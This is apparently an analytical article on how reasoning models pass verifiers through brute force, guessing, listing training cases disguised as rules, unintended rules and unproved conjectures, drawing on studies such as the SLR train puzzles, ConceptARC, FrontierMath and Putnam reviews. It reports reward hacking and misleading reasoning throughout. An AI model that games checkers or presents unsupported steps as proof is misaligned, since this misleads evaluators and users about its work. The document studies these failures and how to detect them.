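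Answers that are hard to guess lower *q* too. A blind guess at a number from 0 to 999 passes once in a thousand times, so if the model solves the problem equally rarely, half its passes are guesses. Asking for three unrelated numbers in that range cuts the chance to one in a billion. Questions with only a few possible answers, like yes-or-no questions, stay easy to guess unless they also ask for something more, such as a reason. Asking for a larger answer also doesn't discourage the model from using a loop that computes it correctly.

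Marking the steps assesses the method directly, which may be what an examiner wants. But the marker is usually another model, and a model in training can learn to produce steps that it scores highly. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which rephrasing the answers removed 43% of the reward gained under a step marker. In another case, using such a marker as the reward cut accuracy on grade-school problems from 71% to 31%. Using the marker only when every attempt had failed the ordinary check avoided the problem.

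A formal proof brings *q* close to zero, provided the formal statement matches the original problem. An audit of five collections of formal problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Formal proofs suit mathematics better than most other work. They also don't favour insight, because the software accepts a proof that goes through every case just as it accepts a short one.

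The checker can also test something closer to what the task-setter wants, and in one training run on logic puzzles that was enough to stop case listing from earning reward. Teaching the model easier versions of a task first also helps, by raising *p*. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes staged training that brought a model to 100% success on a family of problems designed to need a new strategy. A higher *p* may be one reason stronger models use brute force less often on some mathematics problems.

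### Charging for effort

Of these remedies, only marking the steps discourages a correct enumeration. A developer can also discourage it by subtracting a penalty for each token used from the reward. Suppose that testing every number takes 10,000 tokens and succeeds 95% of the time, while inclusion–exclusion takes 500 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.02 per thousand tokens, the average reward is 0.75 for testing every number and 0.79 for inclusion–exclusion, so training now favours inclusion–exclusion.

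If the token penalty is too large, a model that knows no formula for the problem does best to guess, even though testing every number would find the answer. At 0.1 per thousand tokens, testing every number earns −0.05, while a blind guess uses few tokens and earns about zero. A token penalty also does little to discourage enumeration by program, since a three-line loop can run a billion tests. To discourage that, the developer has to penalise computing time.

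The string-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues shows that limiting a model's effort can lead to either valid shortcuts or rule-breaking ones. Their limit of 256 tokens ruled out the slow method on hard problems, and a model trained with reinforcement learning found valid shortcuts. A second model, trained under the same limit to imitate its own successful attempts, also found shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. The authors attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's use of failed attempts, which makes an invalid step rarer if it appears mostly in failures, even if it sometimes turns up in a success. Imitation discards the failed attempts.

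Search is also a useful skill, which is a good objection to penalising it at all. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and search with a checker help most on problems a model rarely solves. A model that has learned to avoid long searches may give up on a problem with a findable counterexample, or on a proof that needs a thousand cases. It may also stop checking its own work, since that uses tokens too.

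The objection applies fully to a general penalty for effort, but not to hidden tests or formal proofs, which reject bad results and leave the solver free to search for good ones. A general penalty makes sense when computing time is expensive or when the task-setter needs a short method for some other reason. An examiner who wants to see inclusion–exclusion can more simply raise the limit from 999 to a number so large that no loop could finish, which penalises enumeration only on that question.

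## Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

The most direct evidence that reasoning models list cases comes from puzzles about trains. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of computer-generated puzzles, each describing some trains that go east and some that go west. Every train has cars with properties such as colour, length and type of wall. The model has to write a rule that separates the two groups, but some models list the eastbound trains instead.

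A program makes each puzzle by picking a rule, then generating trains at random and labeling each one by the rule until it has equal numbers going east and west. So every puzzle has at least one rule that works. The easiest puzzles have two trains and a rule with a single condition. The hardest have 32 trains of five or six cars each, and a rule with five conditions.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 of these puzzles to models from 2025 and earlier and counted the answers that depended on the names of particular trains or cars.

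### The renaming test

Their smallest example has two trains. Train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. Models answer in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and a good answer is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", so a train T goes east if it has a car C and C is red. But a model can also write

`eastbound(train0).`

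which means only that train0 goes east. Prolog treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so this answer also gives the right result for train1. A checker that looks only at the labels accepts both answers.

The checker can't just compare an answer with the rule that generated the puzzle, because the same rule can be written in many ways and a different rule may work just as well. Helff and colleagues instead use a renaming test, which they call isomorphic perturbation testing. It renames all the trains and cars, so that train0 might become t1, but keeps their colours and other properties, then runs the model's original answer on the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still picks out the right train, while `eastbound(train0).` picks out nothing, because train0 no longer exists. An answer that gets every label right before the renaming but not afterwards counts as a shortcut.

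The model answers only once, so a difference between the two results can't come from randomness in its output. The test also works on models whose reasoning is hidden. A rule that refers only to properties passes, because the renaming doesn't change them. But an answer fails if it relies on even one name, so "trains with a red car, and also train7" counts as a shortcut, as a full list does.

Helff and colleagues found that models listed the cases in two recurring ways. On one puzzle, GPT-5 mini listed ten trains by name, from train0 to train9. On another, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has car0_1, car10_1, or one of several other named cars. Each car belongs to only one train, so this was also a list of trains.

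Helff and colleagues worry more about the disguised form because it resembles a valid rule. They suggest that training may push models to conceal the exploit as well as use it. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires an answer of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.`, so a model that has only a list must write it as a rule, which can mislead a reader whether or not training encouraged concealment.

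### How often models listed the trains

The table gives results for eight model settings. The last column adds the lists to the correct rules, which is the score that a checker would give if it looked only at the labels.

| Model | Correct rules | Lists out of 1,000 | Lists in the hardest 250 | Score if lists counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 4 | 1 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 79.5% | 83 | 59 | 87.8% |
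| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 67.8% | 32 | 18 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 54.8% | 0 | 0 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5 nano, medium effort | 47.0% | 368 | 184 | 83.8% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 38.5% | 13 | 7 | 39.8% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 45.0% | 0 | 0 | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.2% | 0 | 0 | 32.2% |

(For GPT-5 mini at high effort, the paper's text gives 84 lists, but its table adds up to 83.)

If lists counted as passes, GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5 models, would overtake GPT-5. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a correct rule 3% of the time and wrote a list 74% of the time, so about 96% of its passes there would be false. The false-pass formula predicts this pattern when a task becomes too hard to solve honestly but its cases stay easy to list.

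The lists do not seem to have inflated the benchmark's earlier published scores, though. *SLR* reports that GPT-5 nano scored 2% on the hardest puzzles, in a run with the same cost and number of tokens. A checker that accepted the lists would have given it about 77%. So the checker used for those scores seems to have rejected most of the lists, even though the paper describes a checker that tests only the labels.

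Nearly all the lists came from the harder half of the benchmark, although GPT-5 nano alone wrote most of them. The effect of longer reasoning is less clear. GPT-5 mini wrote more lists at higher effort, and Helff and colleagues conclude that extra computation may go into finding shortcuts. But AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which covers more models their research group has since tested, shows that the trend doesn't always hold. GPT-5 nano wrote 70 lists at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 4, 57 and 11 at the same levels. From medium to high effort, its lists fell from 13% to 3% of the puzzles it failed to solve, so the drop isn't explained by its solving more puzzles at high effort.

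### What the prompt asked for

The prompt in *SLR* calls for a rule that is true of every eastbound train and false of every westbound one, uses only the properties and relations provided, and is as short as possible. It contains nothing about renaming, new trains, or how a checker will test the answer.

An open list breaks the instruction about the form of the answer. A disguised list has the right form and gets every label right, but it is too long. With 16 eastbound trains, it has to include at least 16 cars, when a rule with five conditions would be enough.

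So the models were not exploiting a checker they could see. They may have learned in training that such answers tend to pass, or they may have failed to find a rule and submitted the best answer they had. Helff and colleagues argue that listing the cases is "not a failure of understanding but a form of reward hacking". But they also suggest that smaller models do it more because they understand the task's purpose less well, which would be a failure of understanding. They accept that their test cannot show whether a model's reasoning explicitly included the shortcut.

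Whether a list is specification gaming depends less on the model's motive than on whether the list is disguised. A list disguised as a rule games the task, as does a table of counts presented as a rule, while an open list is closer to unfinished work. Motive matters more for choosing a fix. If the models misunderstood the request, adding "do not refer to any train or car by name" to the prompt should stop most of the listing. If they kept listing anyway, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation.

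### Whether RLVR is responsible

Helff and colleagues describe listing as specific to models trained with RLVR. In their tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models they class as trained without it wrote no lists. GPT-4o found a correct rule for only 1% of the hardest puzzles, even fewer than GPT-5 nano, so being unable to solve a puzzle doesn't by itself explain listing.

The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI has not published the details of how it trained these models, so the paper marks their training methods as presumed. Ministral is the only family in the comparison that the paper classes as reasoning models without RLVR. It wrote valid Prolog only about half the time, so it had fewer chances to produce a list that worked.

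The OLMo models are more informative because their developers publish how they train them. All three OLMo models in the study had gone through RLVR. OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B wrote no lists, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training than OLMo-3 32B, wrote 13 in 1,000 answers. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that longer training leads models to find the shortcut. That may be right, but it rests on one pair of models and 13 answers.

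The larger leaderboard makes listing look less like a general effect of RLVR. It covers 56 combinations of model and effort, which produced 1,143 lists. OpenAI's models account for 21 of the combinations and 1,111 of the lists. Google's Gemini 3 Flash found almost as many correct rules as GPT-5 without listing once, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 mini wrote no lists either. If RLVR were enough to cause listing, lists should be more evenly spread across reasoning models from different developers. A narrower cause fits these results better, such as training on particular tasks whose checkers accepted lists.

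All these results come from one kind of puzzle. In programming, the equivalent of listing the cases is hard-coding the tests' expected outputs. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) deliberately made this exploit, among others, available to coding agents in *EvilGenie*.

### A training run with two checkers

To test whether the checker itself can cause listing, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles. The model had already been trained on examples and preferences, but not yet with RLVR. One copy earned its reward from a checker that checked only the labels, the other from the renaming checker, and the two runs were otherwise identical. The researchers tracked both copies' rewards under both checkers, with a maximum reward of 10.

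For the copy trained on labels, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and they were roughly 3.5 points apart when the run ended at about step 500. If each answer scored either 10 or 0, about 35% of the answers were shortcuts by then. For the copy trained with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

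This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of finished models, because only the checker differed. It also helps explain the OLMo results. The released OLMo-3 7B, which its developers had trained with their own RLVR, wrote no lists, but a model from the same family learned to write them once lists earned a reward. The behavior depended on whether the checker rewarded lists, not on whether training used a checker.

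The late split also makes sense, since training can reinforce lists only after the model has started to produce some. Once most attempts at a puzzle pass by listing cases, finding the real rule earns little extra credit, which may be why the renaming score stopped rising.

Helff and colleagues did only one run with each checker, on a fairly small model, and don't know whether larger models would behave the same way. The experiment shows that training with a weak checker can lead a model to list cases instead of finding the rule, but not that GPT-5 nano learned to do so this way.

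Their group has since changed the benchmark in response. According to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the dataset now comes with both checkers, and the renaming one is the main validation program.

### A list that survives renaming

The renaming test catches lists of names, but a model can also list trains by their properties. Suppose that a puzzle has these four trains:

| Train | First car | Second car | Direction |
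|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | short, red | long, red | East |
| train1 | long, blue | short, blue | East |
| train2 | short, red | long, blue | West |
| train3 | long, green | short, blue | West |

A simple rule is that a train goes east if its two cars are the same colour. A model could instead answer that a train goes east if it has a short red car followed by a long red one, or a long blue car followed by a short blue one. This answer only describes train0 and train1, but it gets all four labels right and contains no names, so it passes the renaming test. Under the simple rule, a new train with two green cars would go east, but under the model's answer it would not.

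Every puzzle that has a rule about properties also has a list like this. If an eastbound train and a westbound train had identical cars, no rule about properties could tell them apart. So each eastbound train must differ from every westbound train, and a list that fully describes each eastbound train will label all the trains correctly.

The descriptions don't usually have to be complete, either. The hardest puzzles have 16 trains going each way, and cars come in five colours. If the colours were independent and equally likely, a westbound train would match the first four colours of a given eastbound train once in 625 times. Four colours would then distinguish an eastbound train from all 16 westbound ones about 97% of the time. A list of all the eastbound trains would need about 64 colour conditions, compared with five conditions for the rule, but that is still short for a reasoning model's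 output.

The training run with the renaming checker therefore shows that the model did not learn to depend on names. It can't show that the model learned to find general rules, because a list of properties passes both checkers and leaves no gap between their scores. Nothing in the results suggests that the model wrote such lists, which take more work than copying names, but the renaming checker would reward them.

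Neither checker enforces the prompt's request for the shortest rule. On the large puzzles, a length limit would exclude most lists of either kind, but it would also reject some correct rules that are longer than necessary. It would not help on the smallest puzzles, where `eastbound(train0).` is shorter than the real rule.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also find a real rule that differs from the one the puzzle-setter intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside", "above" and "same". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. ConceptARC is related to ARC, a harder set that François Chollet designed to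 test humanlike abstract reasoning.

Most studies of these puzzles score only the final grid. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state their rules in words, and sorted these by hand. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle was designed to test. An unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule does not fit them.

OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 77.1% of the puzzles when given them as text, compared with 73.0% for people. The other columns show the rules behind those correct grids.

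| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, without Python | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3, with Python | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Almost a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Of the rest, 91.1% used the intended idea. If none of the unclassified rules did, the share would be 74.0%, only slightly above o3's. So people used the intended idea more often than o3, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

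The comparison is also uneven because people saw pictures, while o3 received grids of digits that stood for colours. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits, which nobody has tested. They reply that other researchers had used high scores on this text format as evidence of humanlike reasoning.

Classifying the rules took some judgement, but the results were reasonably consistent. When four people independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. It is harder to know whether a model used the rule it stated, though the rule matched the model's output grid in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined. A model's rule could also change between attempts. When o3 tried 48 of the puzzles three times each, its rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 54% of cases.

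Beger and colleagues describe the difference between the scores and the rules as one between performance, which is what a test-taker does, and competence, which is the underlying ability the test is supposed to measure. On text, o3's performance made its competence look more humanlike than it was, while on pictures the models' scores understated their competence. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, and the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often worked out what to do and then misread the size of the grid or the position of an object.

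The train puzzles could also lead to both errors. A checker that tests labels overstates a model's ability to find rules when it accepts a list of trains in place of a rule. The renaming checker could understate that ability, because a model gets no credit if it finds nearly the whole rule but adds one train by name.

### How an unintended rule differs from a list

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule is to keep only the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the digits representing the colours, found those that appeared least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest. This worked on the examples and the new grid because of which digits happened to represent the colours.

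Beger and colleagues "do not consider such rules to be incorrect". This is fair, because Claude's rule fits the examples as well as the intended one does, and a few examples always fit more than one rule. But the score is weaker evidence that the model understands "middle" than it appears to be.

Unlike a list, an unintended rule gives an answer for new cases. A list of the examples would be useless in ConceptARC, because the solver has to produce a grid that isn't in the examples. Every pass therefore shows that the solver got at least one new case right. The checkers for the train puzzles, by contrast, use only trains that the model has already seen with their labels.

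Some unintended rules still depend on arbitrary labels, as lists of names do. Claude's rule could give a different answer if someone numbered the colours in a different order. In a preliminary experiment on the original ARC puzzles, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They conclude that the model had become too dependent on the digits.

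This experiment resembles the renaming test, but the model has to solve the altered puzzle from scratch. The drop could also occur because rows of punctuation are harder for a model to read. Shuffling the same ten digits among the colours would be a cleaner test.

Other unintended rules don't depend on labels. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver had to identify the one at the bottom of the stack. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, since a partly covered shape has fewer visible squares. This worked on the examples and would have worked on every test grid, but it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly uncovered and another shape were naturally sparse.

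It can also be hard to tell a rule from a list of cases. In a puzzle about completing a shape, o3 matched each example's result to its number of coloured squares, which gave it a separate case for each example. It did not notice how the finished shape related to a grey template. Like the list of red and blue trains, this describes the examples by their properties without finding what they have in common. Such an answer can still produce the right grid by coincidence if the new puzzle fits one of the cases.

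## Brute force and guessing on mathematics problems and puzzles

A model could list the trains because it could see every case the checker would use. Most mathematics test problems have a single answer, usually a number, so there is nothing to list. A model can still search for the answer or guess it. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often models do this when a cleverer solution exists.

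### Puzzles with a slow solution and a quick one

Han and colleagues took the 250 hardest mathematics puzzles and the 250 hardest logic puzzles from Braingle, a brainteaser website. After removing ambiguous ones, they kept 242 mathematics puzzles and 236 logic puzzles. These puzzles need little specialist knowledge, and many have both a short solution that depends on an insight and a long one that doesn't.

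In one of these problems, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts. If Sandy gave Sue the same sum, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount.

The first two facts mean that Sandy has five sevenths of what Sue has. OpenAI's o3 worked this out, then reported that a direct check gives $384,615 for Sandy and $538,461 for Sue. Sue's amount has to be a multiple of 7, so a full check covers 142,857 cases, which is easy for a computer but impractical by hand.

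When the prompt discouraged brute force, o3 used algebra for the moving digit as well. Let Sue's amount have *n* digits, with first digit *d* and the rest forming the number *R*. Then Sue has *d* × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + *R*, Sandy has 10*R* + *d*, and the ratio of 5 to 7 gives

65*R* = *d*(5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7).

The bracket is never a multiple of 5, so *d* must be 5. Then *n* = 6 is the only one of the six possible lengths that makes *R* a whole number, 38,461. So even the clever solution ends with a small enumeration, and the paper's version uses *n* = 6 without ruling out the other lengths.

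### How often the models searched

Han and colleagues gave the puzzles to seven models with four prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A stricter one warned that brute force, guess-and-check, unnecessary code or an unjustified step would earn no credit. The other two were these same prompts with a hint added. Then o3 judged whether each solution used brute force.

| Model | Maths, ordinary prompt | Maths, strict prompt | Logic, ordinary prompt | Logic, strict prompt |
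|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 6.3% | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20.0% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1% | 20.0% | 21.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 70B (distilled from R1) | 33.6% | 32.8% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B (distilled from R1) | 36.4% | 35.6% | 22.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 14B (distilled from R1) | 37.6% | 34.0% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.8% | 38.4% | 38.8% | 40.0% |

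("Distilled" means that the model learned from R1's written reasoning.)

The same judge classified about 13% of the solutions published on Braingle for mathematics puzzles, and 10% of those for logic puzzles, as using brute force. These figures are a poor guide to how people solve the puzzles, because whoever writes up a puzzle usually knows the trick and leaves out the failed attempts.

o3 and R1 used brute force least. Han and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models rely on it less, but size can't be the explanation for V3, which is as large as R1 and had the highest rate on mathematics. The main difference between V3 and R1 is R1's extra training in reasoning, much of it with checkable rewards. At first sight, then, this training reduced brute force instead of encouraging it.

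The comparison has a serious weakness, however. R1 often gave only its final answer, so Han and colleagues counted steps in V3's solutions instead. A judge can't find a search that the solution leaves out. The distilled models sometimes printed their private thinking along with the answer, as in one of the paper's Llama 70B examples, which would expose more of their searching. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in what the judge could see.

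The type of puzzle mattered at least as much as the model. These are the rates on mathematics puzzles with the ordinary prompt:

| Type of puzzle | o3 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a special number | 35.7% | 48.3% | 65.5% |
| Arithmetic | 26.3% | 35.0% | 85.0% |
| Logic with numbers | 17.9% | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| Number theory | 11.8% | 25.7% | 37.1% |
| Combinatorics | 4.3% | 8.0% | 24.0% |
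| Geometry | 4.3% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Spotting a pattern | 4.2% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| Algebra | 3.5% | 8.8% | 22.8% |

The samples are small, with only 18 arithmetic puzzles, but the pattern makes sense. An arithmetic puzzle might ask for symbols that turn 3, 4 and 5 into 90. One answer is 3/4 × 5!, where 5! is 120, and it seems hard to find without trial and error. There is much less to enumerate in a geometry puzzle.

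o3 used brute force on half of the logic puzzles in which some speakers lie. In one, three students each take three of four subjects, and exactly two of each student's four statements are true. There are only 64 combinations of subjects, so testing them all is quick and leaves no doubt about the answer.

### What counted as brute force

Han and colleagues define brute force as exhaustive search, but their instructions to the judge also list typical signs of it: using code, guess-and-check, and computations that a person couldn't ordinarily do. Solutions with these signs can be very different. Testing all 64 combinations proves the answer, but stopping at the first guess that fits may not, and a long calculation might involve no search at all.

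The rates therefore measure how often models used a style of solution, not how often they cheated or reached unsupported answers. They also combine right and wrong answers, so they can't show how many points models earned by brute force.

One of V3's failures shows why the style is a poor guide to quality. The puzzle is to find the only whole number that is not a palindrome but whose cube is a palindrome. V3 tried some small numbers, stopped searching and answered 26, although it had calculated that 26³ is 17,576 and noted that this is not a palindrome. A simple loop would have reached 2,201, whose cube is 10,662,526,601. o3 divided V3's solution into steps, labelled each as creative or routine, and labelled only the guess of 26 as creative.

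Another problem is that o3 judged its own solutions as well as those of the other models. It may have been less likely to label a solution as brute force when the writing resembled its own, or better at recognising a search in such writing. Han and colleagues checked o3's marking of right and wrong answers on 20 solutions from each model and found no mistakes, but they describe no similar check of its brute-force labels.

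### Whether telling a model not to search helps

*Creativity or Brute Force?* calls prompting a "powerful mechanism" when discussing these results, but concludes that prompts discouraging brute force have "minimal benefit". The figures fit the conclusion better for most of the models. The strict prompt lowered the rate of brute force by an average of three percentage points on mathematics and less than one point on logic, where two models used brute force more. Only o3 changed a great deal, with its rate on mathematics falling by half.

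Adding a hint to the strict prompt lowered the brute-force rate on logic puzzles to 6.0% for o3 and 12.8% for R1. Han and colleagues report that this combination reduced brute force the most in every model. On mathematics, however, Llama 70B used brute force less with the hint alone, and o3 and Qwen 14B used it less with the strict prompt alone.

"Benefit" could also refer to accuracy, which hardly changed. o3 solved 79.6% of the mathematics puzzles with either prompt. If the strict prompt really stopped o3 from searching on some puzzles, o3 either solved them another way or would have failed them anyway. The prompt could also have led o3 to leave the search out of its write-up, since a solution that mentioned a search would get no credit.

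Han and colleagues suspect that models fall back on brute force when they can't find the insight a puzzle requires. To test this, they asked each model to summarise the published solutions, then compared how often it used brute force on puzzles it had summarised adequately and on those it had not. On mathematics puzzles with the ordinary prompt, only Qwen 14B and Llama 70B used brute force noticeably more often when their summaries were inadequate. R1's rate was 20% in both cases. The pattern was stronger with hints, when R1 used brute force on 18.6% of the puzzles it had summarised adequately and 37.1% of the others. Han and colleagues also conclude that models search more on harder problems, but the puzzles that o3 solved by brute force had an average difficulty of 2.81 out of 4, against 2.80 for the rest.

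### A conjecture used without proof

R1's bare answers show how important it is to see a model's reasoning. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 complete chains of thought by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI, which normally keeps such text private, had produced them by running the model on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI maintains.

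A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest can take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It then submits a short function that returns its answer, often a whole number. The prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning first, but only the answer is scored.

Thirteen of the 29 attempts gave the right answer. In a substantial minority of those (at most six), the model skipped part of the intended reasoning and in effect guessed, which Epoch AI calls "cheesing".

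In one case, the model noticed a pattern, formed a correct conjecture, and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove it. The mathematician who read this attempt thought the model fell well short of a human colleague in not following up its discovery with a proof.

Epoch AI had designed the problems to be guessproof, but a large answer only prevents solvers from guessing the answer directly. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first quintillion cubes. The answer has 72 digits, too many to guess, and adding the cubes one at a time would take decades. But the first five totals are 1, 9, 36, 100 and 225, which are the squares of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. A solver who guesses from these that the total is always (*n*(*n* + 1)/2)² can calculate all 72 digits at once. The formula is correct, so the solver gets full marks by extrapolating from five cases.

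Cheesing of this kind takes skill, since the solver has to find the right conjecture. But the people who wrote the problem may have considered the proof the hard part.

The survey is too small to give a rate for reasoning models in general. OpenAI ran the test with its own software, and Epoch AI did not have all the chains of thought from the run. About three quarters of the ones it had contained hallucinations, such as misremembered formulas, so the reasoning had weaknesses besides unproved conjectures.

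### Missing steps behind right answers

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) looked for a related fault in a larger sample of 215 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The sample left out problems with easily guessed answers. The researchers searched the correct solutions for clearly illogical steps that the model relied on and never acknowledged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, and they then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

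One problem from 2024 asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation

2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ

has a solution in positive whole numbers. The answer is *n* = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended thinking, showed that *n* = 1 works. For *n* = 2 it tried *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 2, which fails. It then announced that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards.

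A proof takes only a few lines. When *n* is 2, the remainders after division by 3 show that *a*, *b* and *c* must all be multiples of 3. When *n* is 3 or more, a similar argument shows that all three must be even. Dividing them by 3 or by 2 gives a smaller solution of the same equation, and this can't be repeated for ever because positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller. Claude had replaced this argument with a single test, which is an extreme case of extrapolated enumeration.

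Arcuschin and colleagues found such steps in 13 of Claude's 69 correct solutions (18.8%), but in 5 of 114 (4.4%) with extended thinking. DeepSeek V3 had them in 3 of 81 (3.7%) and R1 in 2 of 172 (1.2%). Not all of these steps were guesses from too few cases. In another solution, Claude added up 2 + 4 + 8 + … and got −2, but still reached the right answer. The researchers avoid the term "reward hacking", partly because models trained without RLVR also took these shortcuts.

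They also gave Claude two new attempts at each of the 13 problems where they had confirmed a shortcut. Seventeen of the 26 attempts contained a shortcut again, and only five of those reached the right answer. Eight of the nine attempts without a shortcut were right. So the shortcuts usually failed on these problems, and a study of only correct solutions would miss most of them.

Sometimes the missing step is easy to supply. Sun, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, introduced OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and described cases in which models guessed. One problem asks for the largest area of a triangle whose sides satisfy 2*a*² + *b*² + *c*² = 4. o3-mini-high assumed that *b* = *c*, because swapping them changes nothing, and got the correct answer, √5/5. The assumption follows quickly from the formula

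16 × area² = 4*b*²*c*² − (*b*² + *c*² − *a*²)².

Once *a* is fixed, so is *b*² + *c*², and the right-hand side is then largest when *b* = *c*. The model didn't show this.

The same habit failed on a harder problem, which asks for the smallest value of

(*a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴)⁴ + 1000(*a*²*b*² + *b*²*c*² + *c*²*a*²)

when *a*³*b* + *b*³*c* + *c*³*a* = 3. Setting all three numbers equal to 1 gives 3,081, and o3-mini-high submitted that. The true minimum is 2,625, at a point where the three numbers are different.

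On a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model calculated the first three terms of a sequence of fractions and added the numerator and denominator of each, which gave 36, 432 and 62,208. From these totals it guessed a formula for the 2,025th term and answered correctly. Each total is the square of the previous one, divided by 3. The pattern continues only if every new fraction simplifies by a factor of exactly 3, which the model never proved.

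Sun and colleagues chose the harder OlymMATH problems partly because guesses like these tend to fail on them. When a problem has several solutions, they ask for a combined total, such as the sum of the squares of every possible edge length of a cube, so a model that stops at the first solution gets the wrong answer. They did not measure how often models guessed.

*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions as they come out, gives this problem as one reason to look beyond final answers. A model may get an answer by recognising a pattern or by "brute-force enumeration", and most practical uses of AI in mathematics also need a proof or explanation. The project therefore had human experts mark models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the best models scored below 25%. On four competitions that needed only a final answer, the best model averaged 87.6%.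 The olympiad is also harder, so the gap doesn't measure brute force, but it shows that models in 2025 could be much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. Given the research results of 2026, a gap that wide no longer describes the strongest systems well.

### Newer models and newer scores

The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and scores have risen considerably since. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. He had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

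In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Scores from before and after the revision are therefore not directly comparable, and some of the sixteen answers counted as wrong in the 2025 survey may have been right.

A score of 94% shows that models can now find almost all the answers, but an answer found by guessing or brute force counts as much as a proved one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) criticizes FrontierMath and similar benchmarks for this. The survey covered o3-mini-high, so it can't show whether newer models prove more of what they use.

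The best evidence on models from 2026 comes from *Right Answer, Wrong Method* by Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026). They count a correct answer as "solution hacking" if the model replaces the step the problem was meant to test with a shortcut that doesn't properly establish the answer. The shortcuts include enumeration, numerical search, guessing a formula from a few cases, and recalling a likely answer and checking that it fits. A complete case analysis doesn't count as solution hacking if the solver shows that it covers every case.

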